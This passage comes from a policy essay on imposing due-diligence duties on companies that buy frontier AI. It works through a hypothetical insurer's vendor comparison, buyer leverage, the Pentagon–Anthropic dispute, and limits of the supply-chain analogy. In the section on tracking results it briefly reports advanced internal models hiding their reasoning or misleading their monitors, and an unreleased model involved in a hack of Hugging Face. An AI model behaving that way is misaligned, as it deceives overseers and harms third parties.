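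| 10. Would it hold back a profitable model that failed its safety tests? | Nobody outside until it happens |

A buyer would learn most about a vendor's conduct from questions 5 to 8, which are also the ones that need the vendor's cooperation. On question 6, SaferAI found that only Anthropic documented anything like an executive in charge of risk. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives, and it urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override their safety advisers. A vendor that answers question 6 with a name and a date therefore stands out. For information that is not public, as with question 7, the OECD suggests confidential arrangements such as a non-disclosure agreement or disclosure to a trusted industry initiative.

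The last two questions belong on the form even though the answers will be blank or useless, because a buyer with eight good answers could otherwise easily conclude that the developer is safe. No framework in SaferAI's study included probability or severity scores for its danger scenarios, so a buyer cannot even compare developers' own estimates.

Every buyer should ask the same questions in the same words. A developer could then publish its answers once, and anyone could see which questions it had not answered.

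### An insurer compares three developers

A hypothetical insurer has 6,000 employees and a turnover of €4 billion. Its inventory lists 31 uses of AI. Most are trivial, such as drafting invitations, but the insurer wants to move its whole claims department to a single model. Three hypothetical developers make suitable models.

Alder lets outside auditors in. Birch has an impressive framework but has violated it. Cedar publishes its model's weights, so the insurer could run the model on rented servers without paying Cedar, but Cedar has no framework.

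The insurer tries each model on 2,000 old claims and will accept up to 60 serious errors. It then sends out the ten questions.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | €9.6 million | €8 million | €5 million, all for servers |
| Serious errors | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Framework | Published | Published, more detailed than Alder's | None |
| Known failings | Auditors found that two of nine promised tests took place late | Released a model last year before running tests its framework required | No promises to break |
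| Outside checks | A level 2 audit, five months old, that included internal models | Product tests only | Researchers can test the published weights |
| Questions 1 and 5 to 8, which need the vendor | Answered all five, one in confidence | Answered two | No reply |

All three models pass the test of quality, so a buyer that ignored conduct would probably choose between Birch's accuracy and Cedar's price.

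The insurer first asks whether anything rules a developer out. Its board has decided to exclude any company that has not corrected a serious failing. Birch ran the missing tests two months after the release and maintains that the relevant passage of its framework was ambiguous. The purchasing team reads the passage and finds it clear. The team concludes that Birch broke its promise but has fixed the immediate problem, so it keeps Birch under consideration, though another team could reasonably have excluded it.

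The team then has to interpret Alder's audit. Alder has two confirmed failings and Birch has one, but auditors had the access to find Alder's, and nobody has looked as closely at Birch. Simply counting failings would penalize Alder for giving auditors that access. The team therefore gives Alder credit for the audit and asks for proof that the late tests have not recurred.

Cedar is the hardest to judge. The model's weights are already public, so one more user adds almost nothing to the danger from this model, and the insurer would not be funding the next one. The insurer could also study the model closely and keep customers' data on servers it controls. But Cedar cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, anyone can try to remove its safeguards, and having a large insurer as a user would help Cedar attract investors for a more capable successor. If Cedar's models are well behind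 the frontier, the missing framework matters less today than it would at Alder.

The team ranks Cedar below Birch, partly because the opposite ranking would encourage developers to promise less. If buyers punished broken promises but forgave companies that made none, developers would learn to make fewer. The team also has a practical reason to be careful, since the insurer may one day want its model to make payments. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in the tracker's tests when they acted as autonomous agents.

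The board must still decide whether Alder's better evidence is worth an extra €1.6 million a year, which is 20% of Birch's price and 0.04% of the insurer's turnover. No formula can settle this, because nobody can say how much safer the world becomes when one insurer chooses Alder, so the board has to use its judgment. It decides to pay the extra to reward openness and to depend on a company that outsiders have examined.

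The insurer signs with Alder for two years. The contract requires Alder to send each new audit summary and to give notice if it changes the model or weakens its framework. The insurer keeps Birch as a reserve and tells Birch why it wasn't chosen. The insurer also publishes one page that names Alder, lists the documents the insurer requested and received, and states that questions 9 and 10 have no reliable answer.

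The duty would not have required the insurer to choose Alder. If Alder had cost twice as much as Birch, or had failed the claims test, the insurer could have chosen Birch, pressed it about the missing tests, and still complied. An authority reviewing the file should check whether the team collected the available evidence, addressed the awkward parts and explained its choice. It should object if the file contains only a price comparison and three links to developers' websites.

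If two employees spent three weeks on the comparison, at €80 an hour, it cost about €19,000, or 0.2% of the first year's contract.

### Whom the duty should cover

The EU directive's thresholds would cover this insurer, but the number of employees is a poor measure of an AI buyer's influence. A software company with 200 staff may resell more model access than a railway with 50,000 will ever use. Three groups make better candidates:

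- **Resellers**, above all the large cloud providers, because they deal with the developer directly and many smaller customers buy through them.
- **Companies and public bodies that spend more than a set sum** on frontier models each year. At €5 million, a check like the insurer's would cost less than 0.5% of the spending.
- **Any buyer that asks a developer to weaken a safeguard**, whatever it spends, since such a request can create a danger by itself.

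Other companies could rely on shared assessments. A firm of 40 accountants would need to know which developer is behind its software, look up that developer, and record what it found. The OECD encourages small companies to pool their efforts in this way and larger ones to help them.

By sharing costs, buyers could also pay for better evidence than any of them could afford alone. If the 2,907 companies above the EU's thresholds split the cost of level 2 audits of five developers, at $1 million per audit, each company would pay about $1,720. The auditors would no longer depend on the developers for their fees, although they would still need the developers to give them access.

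The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers something similar for products, a rating system for AI technologies called RiskRubric. The Alliance planned to extend it in the third quarter of 2026 from models to AI agents and the connectors that link models to other software. Small buyers have little information about developers' conduct beyond the two sets of ratings described above.

A shared scheme can fail as the smelter audits did, when thousands of companies rely on one list and nobody checks the findings behind it. The scheme should therefore publish its findings and their date instead of a simple pass. Buyers that compete with each other must take care with competition law. The OECD advises them to be open about what they are doing and, if in doubt, to ask the competition authority first.

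### What public buyers ask about AI

Governments could apply the duty to their own AI purchases without waiting for a law on companies, but the best-known government purchasing rules for AI mainly concern the product. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor, protect government data and favour American AI. In December 2025, it added requirements for truthful and ideologically neutral language models. The EU's voluntary model clauses for public buyers follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as good data and human oversight. An agency could follow all of these rules and still learn very little about who at the developer can stop a release or what AI the developer uses internally.

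Germany can already exclude suppliers for bad conduct under its Supply Chain Act. But a public buyer can also press a developer to drop limits on how its model is used. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost the contract when it refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Those dangers differ from an AI catastrophe, but the case shows that a government may value a vendor's compliance more than its restraint. A duty on public bodies should therefore also stop them from penalising a developer for keeping safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

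### Whether buyers are competent to judge

Critics of such a duty can fairly object that an insurer knows nothing about biological weapons or the security of model weights. Even specialists disagree. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each project measured. A purchasing manager who saw only the scores could not tell why they differed.

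The objection is partly right, because an insurer cannot judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was hard enough. But it can check whether the developer published the results, whether the framework required the test, and whether an auditor was allowed to repeat it. Companies already buy medicines, lifts and financial audits by checking that a qualified person has done the work. In those fields, a regulator or profession decides who is qualified. California is only now setting up a register of AI auditors, so for now AI buyers have to rely on weaker signals.

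The duty should therefore require buyers to check facts and leave technical judgments to others. This makes it a modest duty, because a developer that runs poor tests would still do well on the questionnaire if it reported them honestly and kept all its promises.

### Paperwork and good publicity

Companies send out questionnaires every year under Section 1502, but most are still unsure where their minerals came from. A duty on AI buyers could produce similarly unhelpful paperwork. The buyer would have one advantage, since it normally knows who made its model, but its legal department could still turn ten questions into a hundred, and the developer could have its own lawyers write all the answers.

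The law could limit this in a few ways. It could set the list of questions and forbid covered buyers from demanding more under the duty. It could let them reuse any answer the developer has published in the past six months, and require them to report only what has changed since last year and what they did about it. Such a report is harder to fill with standard text than a description of a policy. These rules would reduce the waste, but they would not make a reluctant developer candid.

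The duty could also reward the developers with the best writers, since developers would produce more good documents if customers paid for them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their stance on legislation.

The best defence is to give most weight to evidence that a developer cannot produce alone, such as an outside audit, a penalty or a delayed release that others can confirm. The insurer did this when it preferred Alder's flawed audit to Birch's better framework. Very little such evidence exists today, so in its first years the duty would probably partly reward good publicity. The duty would still be worth having if enough buyers asked question 5, because a developer without an audit would then have a commercial reason to get one. Lawmakers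 could test this after three years by counting how many developers had let auditors in, and repeal the duty if the number had not risen.

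## Influence and exit when suppliers are few

Suppose the insurer learns, ten months into its contract, that Alder has released a new model without an outside test its framework promises. Nothing has gone wrong in the claims department. Under the German Act, the EU directive and the OECD's guidance, a buyer should press a supplier to correct such a failing before it considers leaving.

### From a letter to the last resort

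The OECD describes the possible responses in the most detail. Applied to Alder, they would run roughly as follows:

1. The insurer writes to its contact at Alder, then to the executives who can fix the problem, and if necessary to the board.
2. The two companies agree a corrective plan. Alder promises to have the test done within eight weeks and to share the result.
3. If Alder stalls, the insurer builds leverage. It can make renewal depend on the test, offer a longer contract in return, raise the matter with other customers or a regulator, or warn Alder that it may leave.
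4. The insurer suspends part of the relationship. It adds no new uses and stays on the previous model until Alder has run the test.
5. As a last resort, it moves its claims to Birch.

The insurer could skip steps if the harm were severe enough or if there were no hope of improvement. The OECD often prefers that a company stay with a supplier when there is a realistic prospect of improvement.

Partial suspension suits AI fairly well. A clothing company that suspends a factory has to find its jackets elsewhere, but an insurer can object to a new model by refusing the upgrade, and keep working with the old one for as long as Alder makes it available.

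### Whether a rich supplier deserves the same patience

Supply-chain laws make leaving a supplier the last resort because a sudden departure can hurt the people the laws are meant to protect, as it hurt miners in Congo. That reason is much weaker for AI vendors. If the insurer leaves Alder, Alder's engineers keep their jobs, and the people exposed to a possible catastrophe lose nothing.

Leaving a vendor could still cause some harm. Low-paid data labellers might lose work if many customers left at once. Policyholders might wait longer for their money while the insurer moved its claims processing, and a hospital that changed models in a hurry could make mistakes with patients. The OECD tells companies to weigh such effects, along with their leverage, the severity of the original harm and how crucial the relationship is. But most of these effects come from leaving too fast, so a buyer can reduce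 them by planning the move.

Two other reasons for staying with a supplier do apply to AI vendors. A customer that leaves can no longer ask for improvements, though this matters only if the developer was listening. Its money may also go to a less careful developer, depending on which one the customer chooses next.

A due diligence duty on AI buyers should therefore let them leave a developer sooner than the EU directive does. If the developer refuses a reasonable corrective plan or misses the plan's deadline, the buyer should be free to leave without first proving that leaving would do less harm than staying.

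### What gives a buyer leverage

A buyer's leverage depends mainly on its share of the supplier's sales, its public standing, and how easily each side can replace the other. The table compares two invented buyers. One is a carmaker that buys €30 million of door hinges a year from a firm with sales of €50 million. The other is a mid-sized maker of heating pumps that spends $2 million a year with a frontier developer whose annualised revenue is $68 billion.

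| | Carmaker and hinge maker | Pump maker and frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the supplier's sales | 60% | 0.003% |
| What the supplier loses if the buyer leaves | Most of its work, and perhaps the business | About 15 minutes' revenue |
| Other suppliers | Dozens | A handful at the frontier |
| Time the buyer needs to switch | A year, for new tooling and safety approval | Weeks or months, for testing and adapting software |
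| Public standing | A household name | Known mainly to plumbers |

The pump maker can switch AI developers faster than the carmaker can switch hinge suppliers, so its threat to leave is more believable. But the developer has little reason to care if the pump maker leaves. Although the carmaker would struggle to leave quickly, the hinge maker can't risk ignoring its threat.

The pump maker has the most influence before it signs and at renewal. Once it has rebuilt its ordering system around one model, switching takes longer, and the developer knows it. The OECD therefore advises companies to write their expectations into new contracts. The most useful clause for a small buyer would let it leave without penalty if the developer weakened its safety framework. Keeping a second model tested and ready, as the insurer did with Birch, also makes a buyer's threat to leave more credible.

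A buyer's public reputation can partly make up for a small budget. A children's hospital that explained why it had turned down a developer might influence more people than a pump maker that spent ten times as much, provided other customers noticed and agreed.

### Acting together under competition law

If all 2,907 companies above the EU directive's thresholds spent $2 million a year with the same developer, their combined $5.8 billion would make up 8.5% of its revenue. No developer would ignore a customer of that size. But many of these companies compete with each other, so competition law limits how they can cooperate.

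Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act both restrict agreements between companies that limit competition. Authorities worry that buyers who meet to discuss safety might also agree on what they will pay, share business plans, or shut out a supplier. Good intentions do not generally excuse such agreements. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

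Insurers would run little legal risk by publishing a common questionnaire, sharing public information about developers, or paying an independent body to commission an audit. They should not exchange prices, volumes or renewal dates. An agreement not to buy from Birch until it changes its practices would carry the most legal risk, because it is a group boycott, and US courts have treated some boycotts by competitors as illegal without examining their effects.

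Buyers can therefore question a developer together fairly safely, but each should decide alone whether to leave. This removes the threat a developer would fear most, which is many buyers agreeing to leave at once. Lawmakers could restore some of the pressure by requiring every covered buyer to ask the same questions, since companies that follow a statute need no agreement with each other. They could also state in the law that joint audits are allowed.

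### What the OECD asks of a buyer who stays

The OECD admits that its last resort, leaving a supplier, may not be possible. Only a handful of companies develop general-purpose AI or make advanced chips, and the OECD calls them "difficult or impossible to disengage from". It adds that AI is becoming a basic part of doing business in many sectors, and that the effects of leaving need more research.

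It recommends that a company that cannot leave a supplier report the situation internally, keep monitoring the supplier, and reconsider its decision when circumstances change. It also suggests that the company may benefit from publicly explaining why it is staying, how it is using its leverage, and how it will keep monitoring the supplier.

These demands are light. A buyer could meet them by publishing the same paragraph every year, and the OECD presents publication more as in the company's own interest than as an obligation. A law could also require the company to disclose which alternatives it tested and what would make it leave. The insurer might write that it tested Birch's model in March, that switching would take five months, and that it will start switching if Alder releases another model without the promised test. Readers could check the following year whether the insurer had kept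 its word.

The OECD's wording also combines two kinds of exit. Giving up frontier AI might be close to impossible for a company whose competitors all use it, but switching developers is often merely expensive, as the US Defense Department showed in 2026.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The buyer in this dispute wanted fewer limits on a model, whereas a due diligence duty would have it ask for more. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

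Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called these concerns understandable but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. His position reflects a serious principle, since elected governments, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters and courts for military decisions. The restrictions were also purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or technically enforce its terms.

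The department had only moderate influence as a customer, since its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years. Its main leverage came from the power of the state. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened either to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions or to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Anthropic refused. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

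Anthropic feared that these measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, many times the contract's value. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Yet it kept the two restrictions. In this case public standing gave the vendor leverage. In an April order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a court noted some evidence that refusing had even helped Anthropic financially. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that their app was second in the App Store.

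The department managed to leave. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. A month later, the technology chief of Palantir, a major military software supplier, said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" without operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

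Both men had reason to make the change sound easy. One official told Vincent that a task that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, though the official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than the replacement models. Even so, an organisation that had integrated one model deeply into its systems mostly replaced it in under seven months.

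The case is still in the courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but confirmed that the department could choose any AI vendor. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the majority found the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks. That ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels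 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

The most useful detail for other buyers is Hegseth's remark that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Competition between developers gives buyers more influence, but it helps a buyer that wants fewer limits as much as one that wants more. If most large customers ask for speed and freedom, a developer that insists on caution loses business to rivals that don't.

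### Where departing buyers would go

A buyer that switches from one frontier developer to another changes who receives its money but not how much money goes to frontier AI. Whether the switch reduces the danger depends on how the two developers behave, and it can move work to a developer with a worse safety rating. When the Defense Department replaced Anthropic's models, the replacements included models from OpenAI and xAI, and xAI's grade in the Future of Life Institute's index was far below Anthropic's. The department was not choosing by those grades.

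Buyers who do care about conduct could make a similar mistake by leaving Alder over its late tests and switching to a developer that nobody had audited. They would know less about the new company, and other developers would learn to keep auditors out.

Some buyers could keep using an older model, which is often good enough for summarising claims or sorting invoices. This option does the most to weaken demand for more capable systems. However, the buyer may still be paying the same developer and cannot count on the model remaining available.

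The third destination is an open-weight model such as Cedar's. It may be cheaper, but its developer can neither monitor nor recall it. Nobody yet knows whether a due diligence duty would drive buyers to such models. But the conditions that pushed trade towards gold in Congo are partly present in AI: buyers can leave fairly easily, the developer has plenty of other customers, and outsiders find the substitute harder to monitor.

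How strongly a duty would push buyers depends on the cost of complying. In the earlier example, the insurer spent about €19,000 comparing developers, while choosing Cedar over Alder would have saved it €4.6 million a year. A duty that cheap would add little to the incentive of a lower price. A duty that exposed buyers of audited models to lawsuits, or required months of legal work, could add much more.

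Section 1502 made the problem worse by letting companies avoid the full report if they avoided the region. An AI law that applied only to buyers who pay a developer would repeat that error, because a company could escape it by downloading a free model. The law should cover any large organisation that uses a frontier model, whether or not it pays, and apply the same ten questions to developers of open weights. A buyer that leaves a developer should also have to publish where it went and what it knows about the new one. Some buyers would still choose the cheapest model, but they could not claim the switch improved safety without giving evidence.

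## Where the comparison fails for catastrophic risk

Supply-chain due diligence relies on harms having certain features, most of which an AI catastrophe lacks. If a factory locks a fire exit, for example, a clothing company can photograph it, hear from the workers inside, get the factory to unlock it and check a year later that it is still open. There is also no dispute that a locked exit is unacceptable. Lawmakers could make up for some of the missing features by changing the duty, but the lack of others would leave a buyer with nothing useful to do.

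The number of people at risk does not make the comparison fail. The UN working group's *Information Note Climate Change and UNGPs* applies the Guiding Principles to climate change, which also affects everyone and has countless contributors.

### No results to track

Due diligence assumes that a company can find out whether its efforts worked. The OECD asks companies to check periodically whether harm has "actually been prevented or mitigated". Suppose a retailer buys from 500 factories, and ten of them have a serious fire in a typical year. If the retailer pays for new exits and wiring and the number falls to three, the money was probably well spent.

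The number of AI catastrophes is zero before the buyer acts and, with luck, zero afterwards. Suppose experts disagree about whether a developer's carelessness creates a 1% or a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and then ten years pass without one. The chance of that was 90% if the higher figure is right and 99% if the lower one is. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the higher one a 48% chance, so they would have learned almost nothing about which is right.

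The standards cover potential harm, so a buyer can act before a catastrophe happens. It can also track smaller incidents that might be warnings. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

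Such incidents are hard to interpret, however. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an official guide to Ruggie's principles, warns companies that a fall in complaints may mean either that they have solved the problem or that people no longer trust the complaints system. A fall in AI incidents could also mean either that models have become safer or that developers have become worse at noticing misbehavior. According to Mills, researchers have seen advanced internal models hide their reasoning entirely or give the people monitoring them a misleading account of it.

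A buyer can therefore track what a developer does, but not whether those actions reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is a serious disadvantage compared with mineral supply chains. The smelter audits also checked conduct and missed smuggled ore, but an outside investigator could discover the mistake by tracing the ore.

### How due diligence ranks harms

A company that cannot deal with every harm at once has to decide where to start. The standards base that decision on three measures of severity, plus likelihood. The examples in the table come from the OECD's AI guidance.

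| Factor | Meaning | OECD example | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | How grave the harm is | A court uses AI to set prison sentences | Death, or lasting loss of control |
| Scope | How many people it affects | A biased system cancels financial aid for thousands of families | Possibly everyone |
| Irremediability | How far anyone can restore the victims to their earlier situation | A chatbot recommends self-harm | Not at all for the dead |
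| Likelihood | How probable the harm is | 20% of a chatbot's users report that it shares violent content | Unknown |

Under the United Nations guide, a harm is severe if it has any one of the first three characteristics. An AI catastrophe could have all three to an extreme degree.

The OECD's two examples of likelihood are less helpful. One is the chatbot, and the other is a type of system that people have already misused many times. Both rely on counting past events. Buyers would normally estimate likelihood this way, but they cannot do so for a catastrophe that has never happened.

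The standards also differ in how much weight they give likelihood. The European Union's directive ranks harms by severity and likelihood together, while the OECD gives severity more weight for human rights. The United Nations guide goes furthest, saying that a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm lower priority, and that whether the harm can be repaired must be a key factor in any decision to delay.

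### A ranking that depends on one number

The following comparison uses invented figures. Suppose a developer's contractors employ 50,000 people to label graphic images, and 10,000 of them develop a serious but treatable mental illness each year. Suppose also that the same developer has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a billion people.

To compare the two harms, the insurer treats 20 cases of the illness as equivalent to one death, so the labellers' illness counts as 500 deaths a year. For the catastrophe, it multiplies the number of deaths by the probability.

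| Harm | Chance per year | Expected harm, in deaths or their equivalent | Which harm ranks first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers' illness | Almost certain | 500 | |
| Catastrophe, middle estimate | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe, ten times less likely | 1 in 10 million | 100 | Labellers' illness |
| Catastrophe, ten times more likely | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | Catastrophe |

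The ranking changes when the probability of catastrophe is one in two million. The insurer could check its figure for the labellers by surveying them, and could ask them and doctors whether 20 to one is a fair weight. But nobody can tell whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in ten million. Expert estimates of that chance differ by far more than the hundredfold range in the table.

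Many people who worry about AI would say the middle estimate is absurdly low. If the chance were one in a thousand, the expected toll would be a million deaths a year, and the labellers' illness would be tiny by comparison. On this view, the insurer only needs to admit that it cannot rule out a chance of one in two million, and does not need a precise estimate.

That argument has force, but it would also rank any story about the end of the world above every injured worker unless someone could show that the story's probability was practically zero. A company could also abuse the argument to justify neglecting its data labellers by saying it was working to prevent extinction. The United Nations guide limits this danger because its ranking only sets the order in which a company addresses harms, and the company remains accountable for the rest.

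The calculation also leaves out how much the insurer can reduce each harm. The insurer might halve the labellers' illness by getting the developer to pay for counselling and shorter shifts. Nobody knows how much its questions about safety testing would change the chance of a catastrophe, so ranking the harms by how much it could reduce them would require another number that no buyer has.

Lawmakers can avoid most of this difficulty by not asking buyers to rank catastrophic risk. If they imposed a duty that applies whenever a developer trains frontier models, like the one proposed earlier, they would make the decision once for everybody, and the insurer would deal with the labellers separately. Lawmakers would still have to judge probability, but they are elected and could consult people who study the subject.

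### No agreed limit on acceptable risk

For some supply-chain harms, such as forced labour, the acceptable amount is zero, so a buyer that finds any does not have to judge whether it is too much. Frontier AI would need a limit above zero, which someone has to set, because a developer that had to eliminate the risk could not train a model at all.

In 2024, governments and companies at a summit in Seoul set out to find the point at which the risks of frontier AI become severe. By early 2026, there was still no authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists how much risk to accept as one of the field's unsolved problems. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025),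 an example of a widely used kind of guidance, advises each organisation to set its own limit.

Developers have mostly set limits on capabilities instead of risk. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains, their frameworks name capabilities that trigger tighter security or a pause in deployment. One such capability might be giving substantial help with a major cyberattack. Capabilities are easier to test than the probability of a catastrophe, but limits on them do not define how much danger the developer will tolerate once its safeguards are in place. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance. In its framework, the developer promised to reduce risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word, and it set no such criterion for models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

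Buyers cannot easily compare these limits either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. The paper proposes common thresholds instead. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, these would depend on the expected harm, given how the developer releases the model. For AI that automates AI research, where expected harm is harder to estimate, the threshold would depend on the observed pace of AI progress.

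The OECD suggests that all companies set risk tolerances, including those that only use AI. That is reasonable for an insurer's own claims software. But if the risk is a catastrophe, the insurer's board would be deciding how much danger people in other countries should live with, and another company's board might choose a limit a thousand times higher.

Buyers can object to clear failings, such as a missing test, that show a developer was careless. But they can't establish that a developer was careful enough until governments set a limit on acceptable risk, as they have for nuclear power.

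### No victims to consult

Ordinary due diligence relies heavily on workers, unions and neighbours, who report abuses that audits miss, help design the solution and say whether it worked. The EU directive defines stakeholders as including people whose rights or interests "are or could be directly affected". For an AI catastrophe, that would be everyone alive, which is too many people for a buyer to consult.

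A complaints channel has the same problem. Under the Guiding Principles, the people it is meant for should know about it, and those who have difficulty using it should get help. A garment worker can complain about a locked door on the day she sees it, but someone who might die in an engineered pandemic in 2031 has nothing to report today and may not survive to report it afterwards.

When a company cannot consult affected people directly, the OECD allows it to turn to independent experts, unions and civil society groups. These substitutes work reasonably well for factual questions. For example, an expert on biological weapons knows more about whether a model's safeguards are adequate than a random sample of the people at risk would.

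The developer's own staff are even more promising. The directive counts a business partner's employees as stakeholders, and Germany's law requires companies to open their complaints channels to people working for suppliers. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. An insurer's complaints channel could give such employees another place to report a skipped test.

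An engineer at an AI vendor who makes a complaint has a lot to lose, including a highly paid job and perhaps shares in the company. An insurer that received the complaint would need a specialist to judge whether it was sound, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent the engineer from giving any details. A shared complaints channel run by an outside body with technical staff would be better than a separate one at each buyer.

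Experts and employees can provide information in place of victims, but they cannot decide for them what risk is acceptable. A community can agree to live near a dam in exchange for jobs and new housing, but no one has the authority to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of humanity in exchange for cheaper claims processing. Only a public decision could come close to replacing that part of consultation.

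### Nothing left to repair

The last step in due diligence is remedy, which the directive defines as restoring people as closely as possible to the situation they would have been in without the harm. The OECD's options include compensation, medical care, apologies and a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. A factory can repay workers' recruitment fees, for example. But after a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, there might be no court to order compensation, no company to pay it and few survivors to receive it.

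Remedy would also fail in a much smaller disaster. If a model contributed to a million deaths and its developer owed $1 million for each, the total would be $1 trillion. That is nearly 15 years of revenue for a developer that takes in $68 billion a year, and it would go bankrupt. If ten million people died, it would owe ten times as much but pay no more. Having to pay for a remedy therefore gives a developer no more reason to prevent the worst disasters than to prevent one just large enough to bankrupt it.

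The standards do treat a harm as more severe, and give it higher priority, if it cannot be remedied. The United Nations guide also lists court orders that prevent harm as a possible remedy. Ordinary remedies are still available for harms short of catastrophe. For example, if criminals used a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients could seek compensation.

Irreversibility also affects the steps before remedy. Due diligence is meant to bring gradual improvement, which works when early failures are survivable. For example, a factory can improve its exits after a small fire. But a developer that loses control of a sufficiently capable system may not get a second attempt, so a buyer should give a developer less time to run a missing safety test than it would give a factory to replace a missing fire extinguisher. The OECD's exception for very severe harm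 allows this.

For the catastrophe itself, remedy fails completely. No change to the duty can rescue it, and prevention has to do all the work.

### No clean batch to buy

A manufacturer that wants to avoid funding the M23 rebels can, in principle, buy tantalum from a mine the rebels do not control. Tags, smelter lists and chain-of-custody records exist to distinguish such metal from metal that funds armed groups.

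An AI buyer cannot separate its purchase from the developer's other work. An insurer, for example, may use a modest model that has passed every test, but the catastrophic risk comes from the developer's whole programme, including the model it will train next year. The insurer's fee is pooled with the developer's other revenue, which can pay for safety researchers or more chips.

Suppose an insurer pays the developer $10 million a year and asks it to spend that money only on safety research. The developer already planned to spend $500 million on that research. It can count the insurer's $10 million towards the $500 million, move $10 million of its own money to training and truthfully report that it has honoured the agreement. More than 50 customers would have to pay the same amount on the same condition before the developer had to spend more on safety than it had planned.

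Choosing an older model from the same developer does not solve this either, because the developer can still use the profit to pay for its next model.

Mineral supply chains have a milder version of this problem, since smelters mix ore from many mines. The usual solution is to judge the company, as the American law on forced labour in Xinjiang does with its list of banned suppliers. A duty on AI buyers can do the same.

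As a last resort, the EU directive bars the buyer from making new agreements with the supplier, but it requires the buyer to suspend an existing relationship only "with respect to the activities concerned". Suppose an auditor found that an insurer's AI developer was training its next model without adequate security. The developer could reply that the activity concerned was the training run, which the insurer had never paid for separately, so the insurer had nothing to suspend. To close this gap, a law on AI would have to let the buyer suspend any part of the relationship.

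Judging the whole company instead of the product is workable but cruder. A clothing brand can stop buying from a supplier's dangerous building and keep buying from its safe one, which gives the owner a reason to repair the first. An insurer that holds an entire AI vendor responsible has to turn down a good claims model because of what another department of the vendor is doing.

### Moving money to a rival

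If a brand moves its orders from a factory with locked exits to one with open exits, the workers making its clothes are safer. In the simple case, the new factory's success does not make the old one more dangerous, which supports the idea that buyers should reward good suppliers and leave bad ones.

Frontier developers affect each other's safety much more directly, because each decides how long to test based partly on how close its rivals are. Suppose Alder is nine months ahead of Birch and spends six months testing each new model. Several large customers move to Birch to punish Alder for careless testing, and Birch uses the money to reduce the gap to four months. This gives Alder a reason to test less, since it would lose its lead if it still tested for six months, and its managers may decide that three months are enough.

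The effect could also go the other way. If customers move from a careless rival to a careful leader, the leader gains time that it could use for testing or for training a larger model. A purchasing department has almost no way to predict which will happen. As Mills reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised the company's chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Company leaders have an interest in rules that also bind their competitors, but the proposal fits the view that caution by one company is not enough.

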